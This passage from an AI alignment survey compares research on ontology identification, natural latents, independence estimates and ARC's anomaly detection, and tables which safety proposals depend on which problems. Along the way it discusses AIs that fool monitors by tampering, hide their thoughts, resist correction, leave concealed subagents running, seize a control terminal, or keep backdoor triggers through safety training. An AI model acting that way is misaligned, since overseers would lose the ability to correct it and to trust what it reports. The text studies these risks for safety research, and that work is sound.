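His own method translates the goal. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and it wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc looks for φ(t | s), the probability with which square s in the new model counts as square t in the old one. The translated goal is

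U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

To choose φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction and tests the two together. If the agent translates a square from the new model into the old one, takes a step there and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts for that step. The same should hold starting from the old model, and both models should predict the same observations. A program adjusts the two maps to minimize the total mismatch. In the corridor, the program matched each end with the corresponding end and split the middle square about evenly between the old corridor's two middle squares. The right end therefore scores 1 and every other square scores 0, as most people would expect.

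De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models that share the same actions and sensors, and the calculation becomes impractical for large models. Even in the corridor, the program sometimes settled on worse answers, and he reported the best of ten runs.

A deeper problem is that the test preserves predictions, which may not be what people care about. Suppose the pharmacy AI's old model has two states, a well patient with a normal chart and an ill patient with an abnormal one. Its new model adds a third state, in which the patient is ill but a faulty monitor keeps the chart normal whatever the AI does. The readings in this state match those of a patient who stays well whatever the AI does, so the method translates it as "well" and gives it the full score.

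### Natural latents

De Blanc translates a whole model at once. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which individual concepts are certain to survive translation. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable in someone's model. Λ is a natural latent over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, learning about one part reveals nothing more about the other.
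- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. With ε = 0, either part alone reveals Λ exactly.

The type of a die, fair or loaded, can meet both conditions. Suppose a die is drawn at random from a box in which half the dice are fair and the other half are loaded to show a six with probability 0.5. The chance of a six on the first throw is 1/3. If a six comes up, the die is loaded with probability 3/4, and the chance of another six rises to about 0.42. But someone who knows the die is loaded expects a six with probability 0.5 whatever the last throw was. The die's type explains everything the throws have in common, so it meets the mediation condition.

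Redundancy fails for single throws, because one throw does not reveal the die's type, fair or loaded. It holds for two batches of 500 throws. A fair die gives about 83 sixes in a batch and a loaded one about 250, and chance usually moves these counts by only ten or so. Either batch therefore identifies the type almost with certainty, which makes the type a natural latent over the two batches. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping throws in this way because their bounds on the error get looser as the number of parts grows.

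Two single throws have no exact natural latent. Every pair of results is possible, so any quantity that you could work out from either throw alone would have to be the same for every result, and a constant cannot explain why sixes tend to come together.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example. Any moderately large chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to estimate the temperature of the whole. Collisions scramble almost everything else, so someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

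### When one mind's concept must exist in another's

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models but make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can calculate her latent from every such latent Bob could have if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The first half has a short proof. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice's latent can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

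The second half relies on Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He could choose X₁ itself, because anyone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice could then calculate her latent from his only if X₁ alone is enough to reveal it. Bob could also choose X₂, so Alice's latent must meet the redundancy condition, meaning that each part alone reveals it.

In the die example, Bob might record both the type of die and the exact number of sixes in the first batch. Alice can read the type off his records, but he can't recover his count from her records. If both use natural latents, translation works in both directions.

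The result also holds approximately. In another of the paper's examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. By the theorem, someone who knew the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

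The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on where one part ends and the other begins, and that Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts share. It guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two minds would still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

The choice of parts can determine which concept a natural latent captures. In the example of the vault with the diamond, suppose the parts are the footage from two cameras, and a thief can fool both with the same picture. Each camera's footage then shows only whether a diamond appears to be on the pedestal, so a natural latent over the footage would be that appearance. To get the diamond itself, the designers would have to choose other parts, such as two regions inside the stone.

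### What natural latents leave out

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a foothold and lists what is still missing. They can identify which facts about a gas matter at a distance, such as its energy and volume, but they reveal little about the laws that connect these quantities or the best way to represent them. There is also no known way to go efficiently from a high-level summary back to a realistic arrangement of the small parts. The least developed area is the theory of how a neural network comes to represent the structure of what it learns about. Without it, an engineer who knew that "diamond" was a natural latent still wouldn't know where in the network to look.

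Wentworth also asks why almost all technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines. If this reflects how the world is built, very different minds should use such descriptions too. A reader suggested that the pattern instead reflects how few interactions people can keep in mind. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C instead of −96 °C, because the diagram would need too many arrows.

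Another reader objected that some of the concepts people care about most, such as love, humour and probably consciousness, may depend on the kind of mind that has them. This seems only partly right about humour, because what makes one audience laugh helps to predict what will make another laugh, so representing humour would help an AI predict people. The objection is stronger for how people would revise their values if they knew more and thought for longer. The reader argues that this depends on how human minds work, and that an AI can't learn it from records of past behaviour alone because nobody has done that thinking yet.

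The concepts a system forms may also depend on its senses. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that differ only in their cameras, one colour and one black-and-white, so that only the first may form the concept "blue". This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only minds that make the same predictions about the same observations, but it shows that this condition excludes even two systems this similar.

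### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) has a similar aim but deals with many overlapping concepts at once. In his review *Condensation*, Abram Demski contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which focuses on storing everything together. Eisenstat considers someone who needs only some of the information at a time and wants to retrieve it without reading much else. *Condensation and relevance* compares this to a library's card catalogue, which lists the books to fetch for a given purpose.

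For example, suppose two pharmacies each report daily whether their shared supplier is on strike and whether their own fridge works. If all three facts are as uncertain as fair coin tosses, each takes one bit to store. One report then contains 2 bits of information, and the two together contain 3.

| How the facts are filed | Bits read to recover one report | Bits read to recover both |
|---|---|---|
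| One file for everything | 3 | 3 |
| A separate file for each report | 2 | 4 |
| A shared file for the strike and one for each fridge | 2 | 3 |

Only the last arrangement avoids unnecessary reading in both cases. Eisenstat proved that if two people each find an arrangement that does this for every combination of reports, their concepts correspond. More exactly, for any group of reports, each person can use all their own files that contribute to the group, including those that also contribute to other reports, to work out the contents of the other person's corresponding files. *Elementary condensation* summarizes this as the claim that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are.

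Here the strike is also a natural latent over the two reports. With more pharmacies, condensation could have one concept for a strike that affects them all and another for a power cut that affects a single street. Real data rarely allows a perfect arrangement. Eisenstat has a weaker theorem for imperfect ones, in which neighbouring concepts may contain some of the information that belongs to a concept. Like natural latents, condensation starts from observations that both people already agree on, so it doesn't help them decide which observations to use.

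### Do separately trained networks agree?

These theorems show when concepts would have to match, but not whether the concepts of real AI systems do. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared neural networks by checking which inputs each one represents as similar. They found that language and vision models agreed more as they became more capable, and proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

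Rishi Jha and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They learned to translate embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent texts, from one model's system into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The method worked across models with different designs and training data, well enough to recover sensitive information about the original documents. This is better evidence than a similarity score because the translation could only have come from structure that the two systems shared.

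Margot Stakenborg's *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that models trained almost entirely on human writing or photographs are converging on the human-scale world as people record it. Cameras capture the light that human eyes can see, and people choose what to photograph. Satellite images and medical scans widen the range, but they still come from human instruments. Stakenborg expects that a model trained only on quantum simulations might form concepts with no counterpart in ours, though she reports no experiment that tests this.

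She also disputes Wentworth's favourite example. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists divide its possible states into cells, and the result depends on the cells they choose. Similarly, temperature is average molecular motion in a simple gas but something different in radiation. She accepts the mathematics of natural latents but argues against the further claim that any sufficiently capable mind would use the same ones.

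A reader of her essay reported results that don't clearly support either side. One network design learned concepts it could apply to unfamiliar novels, but only when the training text was too large for it to memorise. The same kind of training signal also worked on gene activity data, a result that is hard to explain by shared human writing.

Two other works from 2026 accept that representations align but question the interpretation. *Reality and Practice* points out that Huh and colleagues compare only the relations between inputs, so the networks converge on a statistic of their training data. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* separates representations that all well-trained systems share from those that only some share. Some differences between good systems may reflect what each system is for, whereas all of them would be noise if there were one best representation of reality.

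Stakenborg grants that convergence on human concepts is useful while developers keep training models on human data. In February 2026, she thought models would stay within that data for now because they could not sustain research projects lasting weeks or months.

Agreement between networks would not be enough to distinguish the translator from the simulator in the vault example. Two models could share a concept that tracks what people would say about a patient rather than the patient's actual condition, and each could still translate the other's version perfectly.

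### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

All these definitions require someone to know whether two quantities are independent. For a complicated program, nobody can calculate the joint probabilities that would settle it. Mathematicians often make progress anyway by assuming that two quantities are unrelated until they notice a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, write the default as

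E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number x around 10,000 is prime with probability 1/ln(10,000), or about 0.11. If x being prime is independent of x + 2 being prime, both are prime about 1.2 per cent of the time, so there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

Anyone who finds a connection can then correct the estimate. If x is a prime greater than 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter. If x and x + 2 were independent, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but it is actually 1/3. The same argument for 5 lowers the estimate by a further sixteenth. Correcting for all the primes multiplies the original estimate by about 1.32, which agrees with actual counts.

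A valid argument can make the estimate worse. Someone who noticed only that both numbers are odd would multiply the estimate by 2 and end up further from 1.32 than someone who noticed nothing. The default can also fail completely. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that would take a quantity and a set of arguments and return a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as accepting any proof, ignoring irrelevant arguments and giving the same answer in whatever order the arguments arrive. Simple candidates fail. One example is a program that returns the midpoint of whatever range people have proved for a quantity. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything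 more about them, it gives each of the four combinations of A and B a probability of one half, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

### Normal behaviour for abnormal reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, wants to apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks, partly in the hope of detecting when a model's behaviour looks normal but has an unusual cause. Suppose the pharmacy's scanner and camera each report a full shelf on half of all days. If the reports were independent, both would show a full shelf on a quarter of days, but they do so on nearly half. Normally, the explanation for the extra agreement is that the shelf really is full. If someone alters the database so that both report a full shelf when it is empty, the readings look ordinary, but the usual explanation doesn't account for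 them. A detector that used this explanation could raise an alarm even if nobody had ever seen this kind of tampering.

ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It would address the vault problem without anyone having to find the diamond among the AI's variables. But in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers writes that nobody has turned the hope into an exact conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

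ARC now concentrates on the more basic task of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of from test runs. The overview illustrates the difference with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 100 numbers and finds 60 scores of +1 and 40 of −1, sampling gives an estimate of 20/100 = 0.2. ARC's approach starts from the assumption that the two scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The 100 results then affect only their own share of the total, so the estimate is 20/2³⁰, or almost zero.

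The second estimate is far closer to the truth, but only because its assumptions are good. ARC connects the assumption that the scores are unrelated with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the scores cancel out about as well as coin tosses would.

The method matters for safety because it doesn't rely on unseen behaviour resembling what testers have seen. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a million test runs have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. A model might also behave well because someone is testing it.

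### Estimates that beat sampling

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, made this work for simple networks with random weights. Their method tracks how the signals in each layer are distributed, using quantities called cumulants. The first cumulants are averages and the second are covariances, while higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. For two signals X and Y,

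E[XY] = κ(X) × κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

where κ(X) is the average of X and κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Dropping the last term gives the presumption of independence. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the cumulants of one layer from those of the layer before. It can keep more of them when a more precise answer is worth the extra computing.

Let n be the number of units in each layer and ε² the average squared error. For high precision and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that the calculation takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common kind. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning a factor of ten million, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger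 for rarer events.

A trained network is harder to estimate, because training creates connections that a default assumption of independence leaves out. ARC hopes to find these connections and supply them to the estimator as advice, much as a mathematician might point out that twin primes are both odd. It wants to record them as training creates them, because inspecting a network only after training might be too late. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no one can learn anything from the finished code beyond its inputs and outputs, and a trained network might present the same barrier. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

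In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is at most a little harder than training the network. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent, and thinks a failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

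### Independence that is more than a coincidence

Two quantities are sometimes independent only because certain probabilities happen to balance. For example, if A and B are tosses of two fair coins and Z is their xor, which is 1 only if they differ, then Z is independent of each toss, although together they determine it. If B instead lands 1 with probability 0.6, then Z is 1 with probability 0.6 when A is 0 and 0.4 when A is 1, so Z carries information about A.

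*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) defines a stricter kind of independence. It describes each possible world as a combination of separate factors, here the two coins. Two variables are structurally independent if no factor helps to determine both. A and B are structurally independent, but A and Z are not, because the first coin helps to determine both. The paper proves that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities that keeps the factors independent.

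The hospital needs this kind of independence between its two stock checks. If their errors are uncorrelated only because two kinds of fault happen to be equally common, a change of supplier could make the checks fail together. The definition also distinguishes the two models of the pharmacist in the previous section. In model A, her orders depend only on a hidden coin, so they are structurally independent of the alerts. In model B, her orders are the xor of the alert and the hidden coin, so they look independent of the alerts only while the coin is fair.

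Unlike ordinary causal graphs, factored space models can also easily include variables that other variables fully determine. For example, a model can contain both the number of vials on a shelf and whether the shelf is running low, which helps when one person thinks about individual vials and another about whole shelves.

But someone still has to choose the factors. If A and B are two fair coins and Z is their xor, the factors could be A and Z instead of A and B, since A and Z are also independent and determine everything. B would then be the xor of A and Z, so A would be structurally independent of Z but not of B. The data fit both descriptions equally well. The modeller can distinguish them only if the probabilities change and the modeller knows which factors the change affected.

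The choice also matters for shared concepts, because both conditions for a natural latent are statements about independence. Mediation requires the two parts to be independent given Λ. Wentworth and Lorell write redundancy as Λ being independent of a copy of itself given either part. This is possible only if that part determines Λ completely.

A concept can therefore be natural by coincidence. Suppose the second pharmacy now reports whether the two fridges are in the same condition, instead of whether its own fridge works. If its fridge is equally likely to be working or broken, this entry gives no information about the first fridge, and the strike is still a natural latent over the two reports. If the second pharmacy then buys a better fridge that works 90 per cent of the time, "same condition" usually means that the first fridge works too. The reports now share information that the strike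 doesn't explain, so the strike no longer meets the mediation condition, even though the strike itself hasn't changed.

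## Which proposals depend on which problems, and what solving each would allow

A proposal can often work with a rough definition. Suppose an AI takes the action with the highest measured score, and every action's measured score is within ε of its true value. The AI's choice is then at most 2ε worse than the best available action, because measurement error can raise the chosen action's score by at most ε and lower the best action's score by at most ε. The choice can be much worse if the measure is badly wrong for some actions. *The Plan − 2023 Version* gives the example of Soviet nail factories, which made huge numbers of useless thumbtacks when planners counted nails, and big useless lumps of metal when planners weighed them.

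In the table below, "exact" means that a proposal needs a definition without such exceptions, because one exception could defeat the safeguard or reverse what the AI does. "Approximate" means that a roughly right definition would be enough. "Avoids" means that the proposal does not use a definition but has some other drawback as a result.

| Proposal | Counterfactuals | Agent detection | Ontology identification | Independence |
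|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | Exact: the variable for the request decides whether the AI mends a jammed button | Exact: an overlooked subagent keeps working | Approximate: rough ideas of harm and of a safe stop may do | Approximate: test orders must resemble real ones |
| POST agents | Approximate: the agent must predict results for each run length | Exact: a surviving subagent may mean the run hasn't ended | Avoids: refers only to run length, so the agent need not repair its button | Avoids: ignores how likely each length is, so the agent passes up useful longer runs |
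| Counterfactual oracle | Avoids: erasures show what silence leads to, but some forecasts go unread | Exact: any agent that reads a hidden answer can act on it | Avoids: answers only questions with measurable outcomes | Exact: erasures must be random, which a good random device ensures |
| Scientist AI | Approximate: a cautious definition of silence may do | Approximate: must separate agents' claims from facts | Exact: needs a variable for harm, not for reported harm | Approximate: dangerous mistakes must be largely unrelated |
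| Impact penalties | Exact: the baseline decides whether the AI puts the vase back | Exact: a second robot escapes the penalty | Avoids: random goals replace human concepts, but miss some harms | Approximate: near-copies of a goal count several times |
| QACI | Exact: the answer depends on what changes along with the file | Avoids: accepts any signed answer, even a chatbot's | Avoids: points to text, at the price of an impossible calculation | Exact: the rest of the world must hold no trace of the old text |
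| Superimitation | Exact: tests every program with a logical counterfactual | Exact: one extra "user" rules out the true hypothesis | Avoids: infers the goal from the user, but may mistake what it refers to | Approximate: only has to rank candidate users |
| ELK | Approximate: helps to define what an AI knows | Approximate: must say whose beliefs to report | Exact: must tell the translator from the simulator | Exact: predictable mistakes by evaluators reward dishonesty |
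| Debate and panels of checkers | Approximate: must estimate how far similar models choose alike | Approximate: must count separate actors | Avoids: uses the judge's own terms, so some faults go unexplained | Exact: rare shared mistakes limit the safety of any panel |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, a hospital that would accept one missed fault in fifty needs only a rough estimate of how often its checkers fail together.

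Designers avoid ontology identification more often than any of the other problems. Only Scientist AI and ELK need an exact answer to it, and six of the nine proposals do without one. Solving it would therefore help most of the proposals by removing a limitation, such as the oracle's restriction to measurable questions.

### Solving one problem at a time

Four proposals need a procedure for working out what would follow from any imagined change, including a change to the output of a fixed program, but having one would not complete any of them. An AI with an impact penalty could still build a second robot, and an AI that obeyed a shutdown order could still leave a subagent running. Superimitation would still need a way to recognise its user. For QACI, the procedure would settle what else changes when the file changes, but forgeries could still outweigh the real reply, and there would still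 be no way to compute the goal.

The designers would still have to say which change they meant. Cancelling this morning's alert and never installing the pharmacy AI are different changes, and a procedure that evaluates both correctly doesn't choose between them. There may also be no evidence to settle a single past case, as with the pharmacist whose orders fit two causal models equally well.

A reliable test for agents would do more by itself, because it would complete the definitions that POST agents and the counterfactual oracle need. Engineers would still have to show that training can give a highly capable model the POST preference, and the oracle would still ignore the effects of its own answers. Combined with the procedure for counterfactuals, the test would also provide the exact definitions for shutdown instructability, impact penalties and superimitation. Together, the two solutions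 would complete the definitions for five of the nine proposals, more than any other pair would. But several of the five have modest aims, and a POST agent that shuts down on time may still do its job badly.

A solution to ontology identification would let engineers find the variable for "the diamond is in the vault" inside a trained network and read it directly. They would no longer need to train a reporter on people's labels, so predictable errors in those labels wouldn't matter. Scientist AI's guardrail could likewise use a variable for actual harm. Its designers would still have to show that dangerous Predictors are rare and that many small increases in risk don't add up to a large one.

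Designers who wanted an AI to pursue a concept, and not just report on it, would also have to direct the AI's motivations at that concept. Soares describes finding an AI's concepts, in a way that survives changes to its ontology, as only "step one" towards this. He thinks an AI that predictably maximised diamond would be an enormous advance, even though diamond is a far simpler target than truthfulness. Defining truthfulness requires deciding which ways of translating an AI's unfamiliar concepts into human ones count as manipulation.

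Independence already has an exact definition, so solving this problem would mean finding a way to establish it for trained networks. Wentworth uses the example of an electronic device to show why zero correlation isn't enough. Engineers design the device so that its stray radio signal has zero correlation with the data inside, but an eavesdropper recovers information from subtler patterns. For example, if a secret number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but the eavesdropper learns whether the number is 0, which is 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. If the mutual information between signal and data is zero, no analysis of the signal can recover anything about the data.

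An equally strong test for models' mistakes would let the hospital choose checkers that don't fail together. Even then, a judge could act only on faults that someone can explain, and copies of one model could still collude. If ARC managed to extend its estimates to trained networks and use them to detect tampering, progress on independence could also reduce the need for progress on ontology identification.

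### Does the order matter?

The most developed test for agents relies on interventions, which require someone to have chosen the variables. Natural latents offer a principled way to choose them, but the two conditions for a natural latent are statements about independence, and the stricter, structural kind of independence depends on a choice of factors. Independence and the choice of variables therefore have to develop together. Solving agent detection would complete the most proposals, but it probably has to come late because it depends on this earlier work.

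An experiment by Wentworth supports postponing work on agents. He looked for a simple probabilistic model embedded in equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria move in response to chemicals. The result was extremely unstable numerically because his definition allowed too many ways to match the model to the equations. He concluded that definitions of this kind omit constraints that people rely on without noticing. One is that an agent's variables should correspond to real things around it, and defining "correspond" is a problem about shared concepts.

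Engineers don't have to wait for the full theory if a rough rule will do. The hospital could require its AI to register every script it starts, and count each one as part of the AI. This rule would cover the antibiotics script but not a subagent that the AI concealed. The choice also depends on how much time is left. In 2023, Wentworth wrote that he would change strategy substantially only if about 18 to 24 months remained, roughly the time he expected to need to build something from whatever understanding existed by then.

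### Abstraction as the main bottleneck

Wentworth ranks the problem of understanding abstraction above the others. The problem is to work out which concepts many kinds of mind would share. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still calls this the most robust bottleneck. He hopes for a theorem showing that certain structures inside trained systems come to match natural concepts in the environment.

Such a theorem would tell researchers which parts of a network to treat as units of meaning. Researchers now choose convenient parts, such as single neurons, and often find that one part responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they have picked the wrong units, though many people conclude that networks are hopelessly tangled. He compares the problem to biology, where gene networks turned out to have far more understandable structure than he had expected. With the right units,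 researchers could train a network on an environment and then examine it to learn what counts as a "thing" there.

The table supports Wentworth only in part. Most proposals avoid ontology identification, and subagents would still block several of those even if he succeeded. He also expects corrigibility to need more work after the theorem, though he thinks people could study some of it separately now. His case is stronger for plans to direct an AI using its own concepts, since those plans cannot begin without a translation.

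### Learners that can interfere with their own correction

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that the shared obstacle lies in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding the results of its actions. According to the essay, nobody can write down the intended relationship between an AI and the person it serves. For example, if programmers define that person as "the agent with access to this specific terminal", the AI might seize the terminal.

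Engineers can train a cat detector even though nobody can write down a definition of a cat. The essay argues that a person's preferences are harder to learn because they don't show in any snapshot, so an AI would have to learn them by acting and seeing what happens. That requires a fairly competent AI, which may be able to interfere with its own training. If it becomes competent before it has learned to care about the right things, its developers may lose the chance to correct it.

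The essay extends this argument to work on natural latents and condensation, which aims partly to make an AI's thoughts readable. A capable AI with the wrong goal has a reason to make its thoughts unreadable. If developers catch it doing this, they can retrain from an earlier version, but if they repeat this until they see no warning signs, they may just select an AI that hides its thoughts better. The essay says predictive systems such as Scientist AI are less likely to interfere with training, but also much less useful.

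This is a good reason to think definitions alone are not enough. A perfect definition of "the patient is well" is little help if the AI can resist training before it has learned to pursue that goal. But the argument doesn't make the definitions unnecessary, and its example of the terminal is itself a failure of agent detection. The essay acknowledges that it lacks a mathematical statement of the trade-off between competence and safety. It also doesn't show that every proposal fails for this reason. A counterfactual oracle that never interferes with its training can still fail because a trading program reads a hidden forecast.

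### Which techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare techniques by the conditions in which they might fail. This matters because many developers plan to combine several imperfect safeguards, and ten safeguards that always fail together are no better than one. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which three standard kinds of safety training, used together, failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a language model.

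They chose seven techniques. Debate and Scientist AI also appear in the table above. The other five are:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model does the rating, guided by written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
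- representation engineering, which finds and adjusts internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs and then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

"Yes" in the next table means that a technique may fail under that condition. "Cost" means that developers are unwilling or unable to make the sacrifices that safety requires, often in performance. "Capability" covers very high abilities and sudden jumps in ability, and "deception" means that a model starts pretending to be aligned early in training. "Emergent misalignment" is broad bad behaviour that follows from narrow training, as when researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. "Evaluation" means that judging work is not much easier than doing it, and "generalisation" means that a model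 applies its training to new situations in a dangerous way.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
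| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three cheapest training methods, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five failure modes, so combining them adds little protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those failures but cost more. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might pay for them, since companies fear falling behind. Dung and Mai prefer Scientist AI because iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task.

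Some entries in the table are less certain than they look. Dung and Mai say in the text that very high capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, and that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. They call the whole analysis exploratory.

They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two have nearly opposite weaknesses and share only one failure mode in their table, dangerous generalisation. But the table's "no" for debate failing under deception relies on proofs that honest debaters can win under idealised rules, which don't show that a deceptive model would expose itself in practice. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair with no failure mode in common, even counting the unclear entries. Combining them would help only if someone pays to build Scientist AI and methods designed for ordinary networks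 work on it.

Dung and Mai's columns describe conditions in which a technique fails, while the four problems are terms that a technique leaves undefined. Representation engineering does well in their table but depends heavily on ontology identification, because the activity that researchers label "honesty" might track sounding honest rather than being honest. Cost has no counterpart among the four problems, since a fully defined proposal can still be too expensive. Collusion is more closely related to them, because whether copies of a model collude depends on how alike their decisions are.

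Dangerous generalisation affects six of the seven techniques and overlaps most with the four problems. If the training examples fit two meanings of "safe", developers are relying on the model to generalise from the intended one. A precise definition could help them design examples that separate the two, though it wouldn't guarantee that the model learned the right one.

### Do the problems need explicit solutions?

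Even if every proposal depends on these problems, researchers might not need to work on them. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Every successful algorithm has to get around this, but engineers built theirs without thinking much about the theorems, because real problems have far more structure than random ones. Programmers also routinely solve typical cases of problems that are extremely hard in the worst case. Ontology identification could likewise need no dedicated work if ordinary training usually produces the translator instead of the simulator.

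The comparison may hold, but the evidence for the two is different. Engineers have seen learning algorithms succeed on a vast number of real tasks, but they have far fewer cases in which a model used concepts its evaluators lacked and someone could check that it reported them honestly. Thinking about the problem explicitly can also reveal a gap in a plan. Suppose researchers built an excellent psychological model of human irrationality and used it to infer what people want. The result would still be in human terms, so they would have to find the corresponding variables in the AI. If they could do that, they could ask the AI what it knows and might not need the psychological model.

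Another argument is that language models already understand human concepts, since they can discuss in great detail what makes a patient well. A model that predicts people also needs some representation of what they want. But a model's concepts may match human ones better in some areas than in others. The concept of an electron is much the same for anyone who predicts the physical world, while what counts as "easy to understand" depends on whose mind has to understand it. Human values and corrigibility may depend on minds too. A mismatch matters less if people first use powerful AI for science and engineering, where such concepts come up less often.

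Understanding a concept also doesn't make an AI pursue it. Wentworth expects AIs to share many human concepts, yet he gave only about a 10 per cent chance that rewarding them in the obvious ways and fixing problems as they appear would be enough to align them. He is doubtful because evaluators make predictable mistakes, which such training would also reward.

The best evidence that explicit solutions are unnecessary is that current training mostly works, even though it leaves all four problems to generalisation. For example, leading models usually obey shutdown requests, although nobody has given them a definition of a subagent. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but he remained very worried about future ones.

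Soares expects an AI's abilities at some point to grow rapidly through means other than training, much as human knowledge came to accumulate in culture rather than genes. He objects that a method for reading the AI's knowledge might then fail just when its developers needed it. Christiano answered that this was too vague to guide research. He considered several specific ways an AI could improve outside ordinary training, such as running its own internal search or finding better ways to think, and saw real difficulties but none that was clearly fatal to his approach. He also argued that an aligned AI would try to keep its own improvements aligned. For ordinary training, he proposed updating the reporter after each small change to the model, so that nobody would have to interpret an unfamiliar model from scratch.

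Christiano therefore recommends working on the hardest difficulties that people can describe concretely, such as ELK. One critic replied that making a vague difficulty concrete may be the hard part, so researchers who wait for concrete examples could miss it. Both positions are compatible with work on the four problems, because Christiano's approach needs specific cases to test and the critic would count a good definition of "agent" as much of the work.

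How much weight to give the success of current training depends on why it has been safe so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. The argument relies partly on limits to what the models can do, since its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses this argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they checked the company's reasoning but did not test its models.

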